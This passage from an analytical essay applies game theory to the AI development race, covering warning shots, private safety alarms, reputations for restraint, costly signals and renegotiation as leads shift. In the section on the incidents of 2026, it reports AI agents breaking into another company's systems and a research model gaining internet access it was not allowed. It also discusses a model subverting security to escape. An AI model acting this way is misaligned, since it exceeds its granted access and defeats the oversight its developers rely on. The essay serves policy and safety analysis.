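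The pacing model of Fudenberg and Koh shows how such a change could affect a race. In their main example, firms that are level with each other can't pace forever if the hazard is below 0.5, and perpetual racing is not an equilibrium if it is above 1.0. Suppose, as in the earlier example of learning from a quiet period, that the hazard above the safety threshold is 1.5 if the danger is high and 0.2 if it is low.

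| | Belief that the danger is high | Average hazard | Effective hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| After one accident | 63% | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| After one quiet round | 22% | 0.49 | 0.40 |

Judged by the average hazard, one accident rules out perpetual racing and one quiet round rules out lasting restraint. This is only an illustration, because it treats the average as a known hazard. Firms unsure of the hazard give less weight to the dangerous case, since a race would probably end early in that case and leave them little later profit to lose. To allow for this, the last column gives the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much to them as it is under uncertainty.

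On that measure, one accident makes joint pacing an equilibrium, but racing remains one too. A second accident would raise the belief to 87 percent and the effective hazard to about 1.3, above the upper cutoff.

### Why a warning might not slow anyone

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan considers accidents such as an AI trading system that sets off a financial crash, or a system that cuts power to hospitals while balancing the electricity grid. He expects them to persuade players that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. But in his model, the severity of a catastrophe cancels out of the choice between leading and following, and the prize for deploying first stays the same.

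An accident can also change how likely players think a catastrophe is, and that does affect the choice. When the winner takes everything and both players are equally safe, a player prefers to deploy first once AGI is worth more than I/π, where I is the cost of deployment and π is the chance that the system is safe. What an accident does to this threshold depends on whom players blame. With I at 10 and a catastrophe costing each side 50, Tan's formulas give:

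| How a player reads the accident | Its own chance of safety | Its rival's chance of safety | Deploys first above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 50% | 50% | 20 |
| Both systems share the flaw | 40% | 40% | 25 |
| The rival was careless | 50% | 40% | 10 |

The same accident raises the threshold by a quarter if the player takes it as a lesson about its own system, and halves it if the player takes it as a lesson about its rival. In the second case, greater fear of a catastrophe lowers the threshold further. If the player also comes to believe that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 90 instead of 50, it will deploy first at any value above 2. Tan concludes that a warning shot would speed up a race between players who each think their own system is the safer one.

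He also cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), who find that people who recognise a greater threat of extinction become more impatient and do less to prevent it. Impatience also weakens restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's main example.

Others doubt that governments would respond. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, uses the Covid pandemic as a test case. The pandemic killed tens of millions of people but did not lead to a global ban on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He notes that this research has little money behind it, whereas the economic pressure to rush ahead with AI is enormous and the argument for expecting an AI catastrophe is more abstract.

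Commenters replied that one failure is weak evidence, and pointed out that governments acted forcefully after the 11 September 2001 attacks and dealt with the Y2K bug before it did much harm. One commenter suggested that a warning could make the leading laboratories slow down without any change in policy, and might give safety researchers a couple more years.

People may also disagree about whether a warning has happened. According to *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a forum post, several earlier warnings failed because even the experts disagreed about what was going on. A comment on the post quotes the writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happened, so some people will see a near miss where others see a minor, easily fixed bug. In the example above, a developer who thinks the accident was just as likely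 under low danger learns nothing from it.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a forum post from 2026, lists eight conditions for a warning to work. The event must be likely, and it must happen early enough for people to respond. It must also be striking, sudden and unexpected. People must see AI as the cause and turn against further development instead of calling for more of it. A workable policy must be ready.

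The post applies most of these tests to several kinds of disaster. A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be striking, but investigators might never establish AI's part in it, and it would also strengthen the case for using AI in medicine. Cyberattacks are easier to trace to AI, but people may get used to them. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, was memorable because drivers ran short of fuel, although the attackers never reached the pipeline's controls. A more sophisticated attack on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 left about 230,000 customers without electricity for a few hours and is little remembered outside security circles.

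The post expects cyberattacks to fail the condition about turning against development. After an AI-driven hacking campaign in 2025, Anthropic argued that the abilities the attackers had used were also crucial for defence. A developer that accepts this argument has a reason to respond to an attack by building better models.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if people did respond to a disaster by stopping the race, it would probably be because they were already worried. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* is more hopeful about the effect of catching a model clearly subverting its developer's security to try to escape. This would show that the model was both capable and pursuing its own goals, leaving less room for other explanations.

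### Warnings that only one developer sees

The accidents discussed so far were public, but a developer may also learn of a danger from its own tests, and its rivals then have to decide whether to believe it. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies two laboratories in this position. Each has a private early warning system and decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. A laboratory that receives a warning may suspect its rival of exaggerating the risk to slow it down.

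The first of the paper's two main results is what it calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is a lag between a change in conditions and the response to it. Laboratories wait for too high a level of risk before acting because they fear losing their place in the race. Suppose each of two laboratories would start the safety project once it put the probability of high danger at 50 percent if it had no rival, but waits until 80 percent because it has one. A single accident would raise both laboratories' estimates from 30 to 63 percent, and neither would start the project.

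The other result is about choosing what to disclose. A laboratory that shows only its most alarming evidence, to make a warning sound more severe, can undermine trust in everything it shares. The arithmetic of the accident example shows why. Suppose that each test a laboratory runs raises an alarm 40 percent of the time if the danger is high and 10 percent of the time if it is low. The laboratory reports one alarm and says nothing about its other results. What the rival should believe depends on how many tests it thinks the laboratory ran:

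| Tests the rival thinks the laboratory ran | Rival's belief that the danger is high |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 5 | 49% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 33% |

With twenty tests, at least one alarm is likely even if the danger is low, so a report of an alarm barely changes the view of a rival that initially saw a 30 percent chance of high danger. A laboratory that had committed to publishing every result would be more likely to persuade its rival when the danger was real.

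The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence. Developers of similar capability should therefore find each other's warnings most credible, while a rival far behind the leader should find the leader's warnings least credible, because it can't yet build the system that prompted them. An outside evaluator with access to both companies could partly make up for the rival's inability to check. An accident that harms a third party is harder to dismiss as a tactic, because the victim can confirm it.

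### What a public warning can change

In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and what firms do depends on what they expect of each other. Unlike a private alarm, an accident that everyone sees, and knows the others have seen, could change those expectations all at once by giving firms an obvious moment to start pacing. It could do so even if it taught nobody anything new about the danger.

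A public accident can also lower the amount of trust that a pause requires. In the stag hunt from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, suppose a side sees a 20 percent chance of losing control, a gain of 1 from winning and a loss of 9 from catastrophe. It would pause if it thought its rival at least 44 percent likely to pause too. If an accident raises the chance of losing control to 30 percent, the required trust falls to 26 percent. For a side that counts defeat as a loss of 5, the required trust falls from 71 to 51 percent. Neither change would persuade a side sure that its rival would race, but a side already close to pausing might need little more.

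This reply to the sceptics works only if holding back lowers the danger, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In Tan's model the rival deploys anyway, so the players have nothing to coordinate on even if a warning shot scares them all. But Tan allows that a warning shot can work if it is severe enough to make players and regulators change the payoffs, through liability for unsafe deployment or an agreement to share the prize.

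In Tan's formulas, even modest versions of these remedies make players less willing to deploy first. In the example with a deployment cost of 10 and a 50 percent chance of safety, a player deploys first once AGI is worth more than 20. A liability of 20 on an unsafe leader doubles this threshold to 40, and so does giving the loser a quarter of the prize. Tan thinks liability is most useful against severe but survivable accidents, where the damage is finite and a regulator can set a realistic amount of collateral.

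### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Several events that might count as warning shots happened within a few months in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. That month, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace development deliberately.

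The letter is weak evidence that the intrusion changed anyone's mind, because its argument is based on the prospect that AI will soon automate AI research, and it doesn't mention an accident. It also says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is the problem that race models study. The signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not commit their employers to doing so.

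By August some observers thought the race had eased. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the moment to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He noted one difference, that AI developers had no formal agreement to slow down. Drivers slow down because officials penalise anyone who doesn't.

On 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours. The coordination argument needs this kind of quick, public shift in expectations, which came about two months after the intrusion. But ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) judged that carrying out the agreement would be harder, and Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic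 and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

OpenAI had another incident in September, when one of its research models gained limited internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. The company paused training of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of those models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. During the pause it used teams of AI agents to test its containment, fixed the flaws they found, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

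OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, so a rival that relied on its announcements would have learned of it 22 days late. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that, since July, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

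The hundred notices all came from one company's review of its own agents, and many may have the same cause, so counting each as independent evidence in a Bayesian update would greatly overstate what they show about the danger of AI in general. But they do make it harder to treat the July intrusion as a freak event.

Anthropic slowed next. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, announcing that the company would postpone pre-training its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic capabilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research runs continued, which Amodei said would make up for some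 of the delay but by no means all.

He stressed that no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had decided to require a higher safety standard for the next generation than it could yet meet. A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. UA.News doesn't report that OpenAI matched Anthropic's delay, and reports of OpenAI's own pause in September mention no rival that paused with it.

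### How the two sides fared

Two leading developers paused their most advanced training within about ten weeks of each other, so the sceptics who expected no response were wrong. Neither paused because a new law required it, much as the commenter on Soares's post had suggested. But the commenter had hoped for a pause of a couple of years, while one developer stopped for 11 days and the other for at least six weeks.

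Gan's model gives an idea of how much delays of this size would reduce the risk. At racing speed, a month of delay across the industry lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083. If all three laboratories in the model took six weeks longer, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 72 percent. If only one did, the chance would fall to about 74 percent. These estimates assume that the delay comes from slightly slower research throughout. A pause near the end of the race could reduce the risk more, because Gan places three quarters of the danger in the last three months at full speed. He also finds that if only one laboratory adopted the pace set by a common rule, its rivals would slow only part of the way to that pace.

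OpenAI's response to its September incident also fits the sceptics' account. The company treated the incident as a security problem, repaired its defences and resumed. That may well have made its research safer, but it did not make a slower race more attractive. The warnings of 2026 would pass Tan's test only if they changed the payoffs, and so far they have not. As Gan notes, the White House accord that six companies signed in September sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Officials and the signatories met on 3 December and agreed on dates for external auditors and internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

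Amodei went further in his second essay. He argued that only a law could bring every company into line, and he proposed that companies assess risks before each new training run as well as before a release. If Congress passed such a law, the incidents of 2026 might be part of the reason. It would be hard to say how large a part, since employees and executives were already asking for slower development because of automated research.

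The pauses also can't show whether one developer's accident changes another's behaviour. OpenAI stopped because its own model had escaped its limits, and a company would do that even if it had no rivals. Anthropic is the better test, since it slowed without a triggering incident, but it may have learned from OpenAI's accidents or reached the same decision from its own research. It had also listed its shares on the Nasdaq eleven days before the essay appeared, and a law like the one Amodei proposed would bind its competitors too. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics' warning that such laws could mainly protect established companies.

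A rival that didn't match a pause may still have been willing to slow down later. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. Outsiders don't know whose internal models were ahead when OpenAI stopped or when Anthropic delayed, so they can't tell whether a rival was catching up or had no intention of slowing.

Changes in total speed are also hard to detect. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up covers the whole year from October 2025, so it can't show whether the pace changed after the July intrusion or the September endorsements.

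Anthropic's delay may soon provide some evidence. Amodei said that the company would extend the delay if progress on security was not good enough by January. By then, its competitors will have known about the delay for more than a month, long enough to postpone a training run of their own.

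## Whether a reputation for restraint or toughness can be built

Rivals will learn more from a pause like Anthropic's if they take it as a sign of how the company will behave next time. In game theory, a player's reputation is the probability that others assign to it being a certain type, such as one that always retaliates or one that never stops. They start out unsure of the player's type and revise that probability as they watch how the player acts.

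### How a small doubt deters challengers

Economists first studied reputations for toughness in models of shops. Reinhard Selten described a chain store that faces a new challenger in each of several towns in turn. A challenger gets 0 if it stays out, 0.5 if it enters and the store shares the market, and −0.5 if it enters and the store starts a price war. In each town, the store gets 2 if the challenger stays out, 0 if it shares the market and −1 if it fights.

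In the last town, the store has no later challengers to deter, so it shares the market, and the challenger enters. By backward induction, the same happens in every earlier town, even though fighting early challengers might seem to deter later ones.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) adds a small chance that the store is tough, meaning it gains from fighting. An ordinary store now has a reason to fight too, because sharing the market even once would prove that it isn't tough, and every later challenger would enter. A challenger stays out if its belief that the store is tough exceeds b^n, where b is its gain from sharing the market and n is the number of rounds left, including its own. With b at 0.5, that belief must exceed 50 percent in the last round, about 3 percent with five rounds left, and about 0.1 percent with ten.

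The required belief halves with each extra round because a fight is evidence that the store is tough. A challenger enters only if it sees at least a 50 percent chance that the store will share, so if the store fights, Bayes' rule at least doubles the belief that it is tough. Four such fights would raise a belief that starts just above 3 percent to more than 50 percent, and nobody would enter the last town. Fighting early is therefore worth the cost to an ordinary store, and challengers who foresee this stay out.

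Milgrom and Roberts (1981), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, get the same pattern from a different doubt, with challengers suspecting that the store may be following a simple rule of always fighting or always sharing. The longer the series of challengers, the more a reputation is worth and the more profit the store will give up for it. As the doubt shrinks towards zero, the threat can still deter challengers, but price wars almost disappear, so a reputation that works well leaves few fights to study.

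### How a small doubt supports restraint

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, apply the idea to cooperation. In the race game from the first section, two developers who know which round is the last will race in every round. But suppose B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that A is a copier, who paces in the first round and then repeats B's previous move. An ordinary A gains by behaving like a copier, because racing in the first round would reveal that it isn't one, and both would then race until the end. B gains by pacing, because it expects A to copy its move.

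With the race game's payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1, their formula shows that nobody races while more than 63 rounds remain. This holds in every equilibrium for which no other equilibrium is better for both players. The limit of 63 rounds is the same for a game of any length, so in a game of 1,000 rounds the developers hold back in at least 937. If B sees only a 1 percent chance that A is a copier, racing could start with 603 rounds left.

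An AI race probably has far fewer than 63 rounds, which would take 21 years at four months each. Kreps and colleagues say their bounds are loose, so restraint may also last through much of a shorter race, but their proof doesn't guarantee it. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory in an experiment and found that it predicted behaviour well.

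The result depends on what the players doubt. If B is instead unsure whether A prefers joint restraint to racing alone, while A has no such doubt about B, both race throughout. If each has this doubt about the other, restraint becomes possible, but only if each also expects the other to hold back. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing the initial doubt carefully, and they saw nothing in game theory to guide the choice. Applying these models to AI therefore requires evidence about what developers suspect of each other.

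### Which reputation helps in a race

In the race game, B's best choice depends on which kind of player it takes A to be:

| What B expects A to do | B's payoff per round if it paces | B's payoff per round if it races |
|---|---|---|
| Always race | 0 | 1 |
| Always pace | 3 | 5 |
| Copy B's last move | 3 | 5 once, then 1 |

B has a reason to hold back only if A is known for reciprocating, which requires A to be willing to race after a breach. If A is known for holding back unconditionally, B is tempted to exploit that by racing, and if A is known for never stopping, B races too.

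A reputation for never stopping can still help a developer if it makes rivals give up, just as the chain store's reputation keeps challengers out. In the patent races described earlier, a firm that is slightly behind may quit for this reason. But an AI developer that quits may lose far more than a challenger that stays out of one town, and it remains exposed to any disaster its rival causes.

Two players may also both try to look tough. Kreps and Wilson extend their model to a store and a single challenger, each unsure whether the other is tough, which produces a war of attrition. Suppose each side gains 1.5 times as much by winning as it loses by fighting over the same period. If the challenger has a 5 percent chance of being tough and the store a 10 percent chance, their formulas give a 50 percent chance that the challenger backs out at once. If it doesn't, the fight has an even chance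 of lasting through more than 40 percent of the contest. Two ordinary players can thus hurt each other for a long time only because each might be tough.

### A rival that may never stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where each firm fears that the other is a commitment type that never stops developing. In their numerical example, also used in the section on detection, a joint stop is worth 10 per unit of current profit and racing forever is worth 1.18. Suppose news of a stop takes two units of time to arrive on average.

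A firm that stops first gets 3.24 if its rival is rational, because the rival stops when it hears the news. If the rival never stops, the firm gets only 0.74. When p is the probability that the rival is rational, stopping first beats racing forever if

p × 3.24 + (1 − p) × 0.74 ≥ 1.18

which requires p to be at least 17 percent.

Two firms could also plan to stop at the same moment, but each would be tempted to keep racing until it confirmed that the other had stopped. If the rival is rational, waiting for confirmation is worth 5.45 and stopping as planned is worth 10. If the rival never stops, waiting is worth 1.18 and stopping is worth 0.74. Stopping as planned is better if p, the probability that the rival is rational, is at least 9 percent.

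These two thresholds divide the example into regions of low, intermediate and high trust. Below 9 percent, rational firms never stop and a disaster is certain. Between 9 and 17 percent, there is one equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately and another in which they race forever. Above 17 percent, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, although two rational firms may still fail to stop. The chance that they fail to stop falls quickly as trust rises, and is at most about 4 percent when p is 50 percent.

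Faster detection lowers one threshold and raises the other:

| Average time until the news arrives | p needed to stop together | p needed to stop first | Outcome if p is 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% | Stopping together or racing forever |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% | Racing forever |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% | Racing forever |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% | Racing forever is not an equilibrium |

When news travels faster, a rational rival responds to a stop sooner, so a firm loses less by stopping first. But a firm also loses less by waiting to confirm that its rival has stopped, which tempts firms to break a plan to stop together. At a p of 8.3 percent, moderately faster news makes the joint stop unsustainable, and only much faster news makes stopping first worthwhile. Even then, the improvement may be small. In the last row, Fudenberg and Koh's guarantee allows up to a 90 percent chance that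 two rational firms race forever.

Faster news can't fully replace trust either. Even with instant news, a firm would still need to put p at about 5 percent before stopping first.

All these thresholds are low because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as endless racing. With the pacing example's profit and discount rates, a hazard of 0.5 a year, and news that takes an average of one year to arrive, p must be at least 78 percent for stopping together and 88 percent for stopping first. Developers who are more impatient and see less danger would therefore need much more confidence in each other to stop.

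The firms in this model also have little chance to earn trust beforehand. Only stopping shows that a firm is rational, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. Real developers can take smaller steps, such as a delay, and see how rivals respond.

### Do rivals judge by past behaviour?

In reputation models, players treat past behaviour as evidence of what a rival is like. Political scientists disagree about whether governments do this. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer argued that decision-makers explain a rival's unwelcome behaviour by its character and its welcome behaviour by its circumstances. On his account, an adversary can gain a reputation for resolve by standing firm but rarely gets one for weakness by backing down.

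In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied crises from the 1930s and the Cold War. He concluded that leaders judged a threat by the other side's current power and interests, and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word before.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo responded in 2015 with statistics on international disputes, finding that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. They argued that reputation has much of its effect before a crisis begins, because potential challengers avoid resolute countries. Researchers who study only crises will miss this effect, just as someone who only counted price wars would underestimate the effect of the chain store's reputation in Milgrom and Roberts's model.

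If Mercer is right, a developer will find it hard to build a reputation for restraint. Rivals would welcome its slowdown but attribute it to a shortage of chips or a security problem. They could easily read OpenAI's September pause this way, since it followed a model's escape from its limits. If Press is right, rivals will ignore the history of pledges and judge whether a developer is in a position to slow down now. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's evidence gives the most support to the idea that reputations matter in general, but it concerns countries that backed down under threat, and a developer that slows voluntarily may look quite different.

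### Promises to pause

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei spoke in favour of a slowdown if others joined. Rivals can learn little about either speaker from these remarks, because a developer that intended never to stop could say the same thing without giving anything up. The remarks could still help in the intermediate region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms trust each other enough to stop together but may race because each expects the other to.

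Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out the protections that more capable models would need. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability.

Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026, a month after the Davos remarks. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. Semafor reports that an executive also said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and the company would no longer pause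 if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's revision of its pledge ended any reputation it had for unconditional restraint, since a player committed to that would have kept the pledge. This need not be a great loss, because in the race game such a reputation only encourages rivals to race. A reciprocator would also have revised the pledge if its rivals had never matched it.

But an opportunist would have given the same explanation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. He also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. If rivals reason this way, one company's revision lowers trust in every company.

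The new condition is also hard to check. A rival that sees Anthropic press on without adequate protections can't easily tell whether the company has broken its word or lacks a significant lead, because outsiders don't know exactly how far ahead its internal models are.

Anthropic later promised embedded evaluators and kept that promise within about a month, while critics thought OpenAI's programme fell short of what Altman had promised.

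Anthropic's delay of its next flagship model is a stranger case. Waiting for safety work to catch up is close to what the company's 2023 pledge would have required, but the company did so nine months after dropping the pledge, and without saying that it needed a lead to do so. A rival could take this as better evidence of restraint than the pledge was, because the company gave something up without having promised to. It should be clear in January whether the company also keeps its promise to extend the delay if necessary.

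### What a costly signal would be

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, models how states that mistrust each other can build trust through costly signals. He finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He applies the model to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. In December 1988, for example, Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for matching cuts.

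Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe the disagreement over how much such signals can achieve. Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about each other, expect even well-meaning states to end up competing. Others argue that well-meaning states should always be able to find a signal that requires enough sacrifice to be believed, but not so much that sending it is too risky.

In the race game, a signal can lower the sender's payoff and still fail to show that the sender is trustworthy. Suppose A is either trustworthy or an opportunist. Both types get 1 if both developers race and 3 if both pace. If A races while B paces, an opportunist gets 5, but a trustworthy A gets only 2 because it cares about the added danger. A signal that persuades B to pace would raise a trustworthy A's payoff from 1 to 3 and an opportunist's from 1 to 5, before subtracting the loss from sending it. If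 that loss is the same for both types, an opportunist will accept a loss of up to 4 and a trustworthy developer only 2, so an opportunist will send any signal that a trustworthy developer would. A useful signal must therefore reduce an opportunist's payoff by more than 4 and a trustworthy developer's by less than 2.

A pause by the leader could meet this condition. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a leader that slows down reduces the danger to everyone, which a developer that fears the danger counts as a benefit. If the pause costs 4.5 in lost profit, a trustworthy leader that values the added safety at 3 has a net loss of 1.5 and will pause. An opportunist that sees no danger loses the full 4.5 and will not pause. A developer that is level with a racing rival or behind it can't reduce the danger by pausing, so both types would lose about the same amount, and a pause is weak evidence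 of which type the developer is.

By this test, how informative Anthropic's delay was depends on whether the company was ahead. The delay's cost was probably modest. If racing adds 40 percent a year to profit growth, as in the pacing example, six weeks without progress leaves profits about 4.5 percent lower than they would have been.

Admitting outside evaluators can help an agreement hold even if it reveals nothing about a developer's character. Suppose evaluators would catch 80 percent of breaches at once, and B would then race too. An opportunist that cheated would expect a payoff of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, which is less than the 3 it gets by pacing. It would therefore keep to the agreement, and B wouldn't need to know which type it faced.

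### Who would see the signal

In the chain-store model, every later challenger sees how the store treated the earlier ones. In an AI race, rivals see a developer's releases and announcements, while evaluators see much more but can't publish all of it. If a developer's reputation rests on evaluators' findings, it also depends on the evaluators' own reputation.

Employees are well placed to notice a broken promise, because they know which models the company is training. But they may not want to enforce a pause. Fortune (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories of the July letter and said they didn't want a pause.

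A government could try to reassure another by passing a law that limits its own developers. Foreign officials can read a law, and repealing it is harder than rewriting a company policy. Anthropic, for example, issued three further versions of its policy in the three months after it removed the pledge. A foreign government would still have to judge whether the other government enforced the law, and it would have the most reason to doubt this if the country began to lose its lead because of the limits.

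## Whether rivals can keep renegotiating as the lead shifts

A deal between rivals may stop suiting one of them when the lead changes. In the race game from the first section, each side gets 3 a round if both pace and 1 if both race. Suppose two states agree to pace, and a few rounds later one is so far ahead that an open race would give it 3.5 a round and its rival 0.5. The leader now does better by leaving than by keeping a deal that gives it 3. But pacing still produces 6 a round in total, against 4 for racing. If they split the gain of 2 equally, the leader gets 4.5 and the laggard gets 1.5, so both prefer the new deal to a race.

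Renegotiation can save an agreement that would collapse under fixed terms. But a state that expects to grow weaker may prefer to act while it is still strong, because its rival can reopen any promise later, when the state has less to bargain with.

### Holding out for better terms

Political scientists used to treat cooperation between states mainly as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the difficulty is stopping either side from cheating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects that states must first settle which of many possible treaties to enforce. In his model, two states choose between two deals, each favouring one of them. Until one state concedes, both suffer from having no deal. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen terms. Each notices a breach only after a lag, then stops cooperating permanently (a grim trigger).

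Suppose a deal between two states to limit AI training is worth 1 a year in total. One version gives the leader 0.75 and the laggard 0.25, and the other reverses the shares. Without a deal, each state loses 0.5 a year. A state that cheats gets 3 a year until its rival notices.

If the states discount the future at 10 percent a year, the better deal is worth 0.5/0.1, or 5, more than the worse one. A state that waits another year gives up the 0.25 it would get by conceding and loses another 0.5, for a total of 0.75. Waiting is worthwhile only if the rival has at least a 15 percent chance of conceding each year. In the equilibria with delay, each side concedes at that rate, so one of them gives in after 3.3 years on average.

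More patient states value the better deal more, so they wait longer for it. Fearon's formulas give:

| Discount rate per year | Longest lag at which either deal can be enforced | Average wait for a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8 years | 6.7 years |
| 10% | 2.4 years | 3.3 years |
| 30% | 10 months | 1.1 years |
| 60% | 5 months | 7 months |

In Fearon's model, patience makes a deal easier to enforce but can delay agreement, though in some equilibria one side concedes at once. Fearon accepts that real negotiators can usually offer compromises between the model's two deals. In models that allow this, states that know each other's interests tend to agree immediately. When states don't know each other's interests, long delays can return, because a state holds out to show that it can do without a deal.

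Two features of an AI race should shorten the wait for a deal. First, racing during the talks is dangerous, which raises the cost of having no deal. If that cost were 2 a year instead of 0.5, the average wait at a 10 percent discount rate would fall from 3.3 years to 1.1. Second, the race may end soon, and Fearon finds that states settle sooner when the benefits of cooperation will last only a short time. States that expect superintelligence within a few years therefore have less reason to haggle, although cheating also becomes harder to deter as the end approaches.

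A shift in the lead can undermine a signed deal. The state with the smaller share is more tempted to cheat, especially if it would lose little without a deal. Suppose a state accepts a share of 0.25 when it would lose 0.5 a year without a deal, then pulls ahead until it would lose only 0.1. At a 10 percent discount rate, the longest detection lag at which it would still comply falls from 2.4 years to 1.2. Unless the states renegotiate in its favour, they need to detect breaches about twice as fast.

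### When the lead grows too fast

The laggard may not wait to renegotiate if it expects its position to collapse. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, studies states that divide a stream of benefits and can't commit to future divisions. Either state can fight to lock in a share, but fighting destroys part of the benefits.

Suppose the benefits are worth 1 a year and the discount factor is 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. If the laggard attacks now, it has a 50 percent chance of winning the whole stream, but the fight would destroy 20 percent of the stream's value. A fight now is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10, or 4, to each side. The leader is using AI to speed up its own research, and by next year the laggard's chance of winning will be only 10 percent.

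The leader could try to prevent an attack by offering the laggard more. But from next year the leader could secure 7.2 by fighting (0.9 × 0.8 × 10), so it will never accept less. This leaves at most 2.8 for the laggard, worth 2.52 today. Even if the leader also gave up everything this year, its offer would total 3.52, less than the 4 the laggard expects from attacking now. So the laggard attacks, even though fighting leaves the two with a total of 8 instead of the 10 they could have shared peacefully.

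The leader would gladly promise not to exploit its strength, and the laggard would gladly accept, but both know the promise would be worthless once the leader dominates, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If the laggard's chance of winning fell by only 10 points a year, the leader could credibly offer it more each year than an attack is worth, so a bargain would still be possible. In the example, bargaining must fail if the chance drops by more than 33 points in a single year, or by more than 25 points if the states are extremely patient. If their discount factor is 0.7, no drop from 50 percent is large enough to rule out a bargain. Tingley similarly finds that a greater chance of continued interaction makes war more likely when one side's bargaining strength is about to rise. So the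 patience that sustains restraint in a repeated game between equals can undermine it when the lead is growing.

Powell's argument applies to any destructive act that locks in a share, including coups and civil wars. A reckless sprint for a decisive prize would also qualify, with the chance of disaster replacing the damage from fighting. For very patient states, a sprint with a 10 percent risk of ruining both sides would become unavoidable after a shift of more than 11 points, while one with a one-in-three risk would require a shift of more than 50. Shared danger makes bargaining more robust here because it makes the alternative to a deal worse for both sides.

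The advantage of surprise creates the same problem, since a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first. If a fight would destroy 20 percent of the benefits, and striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points, no division of the benefits satisfies both sides. This matters for plans to restrain a rival by threatening to attack its data centres, because such an attack might be most effective as a surprise.

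### Sharing technology instead of paying

In the example, the leader fails to buy peace because the laggard will soon lose the threat that would make the leader keep paying. The pact that Stafford and Trager study avoids this because the leader shares knowledge, instead of paying money, in return for the laggard's restraint. The laggard can then still resume racing if the leader stops sharing, so the pact can hold when a promise of payment wouldn't be credible.

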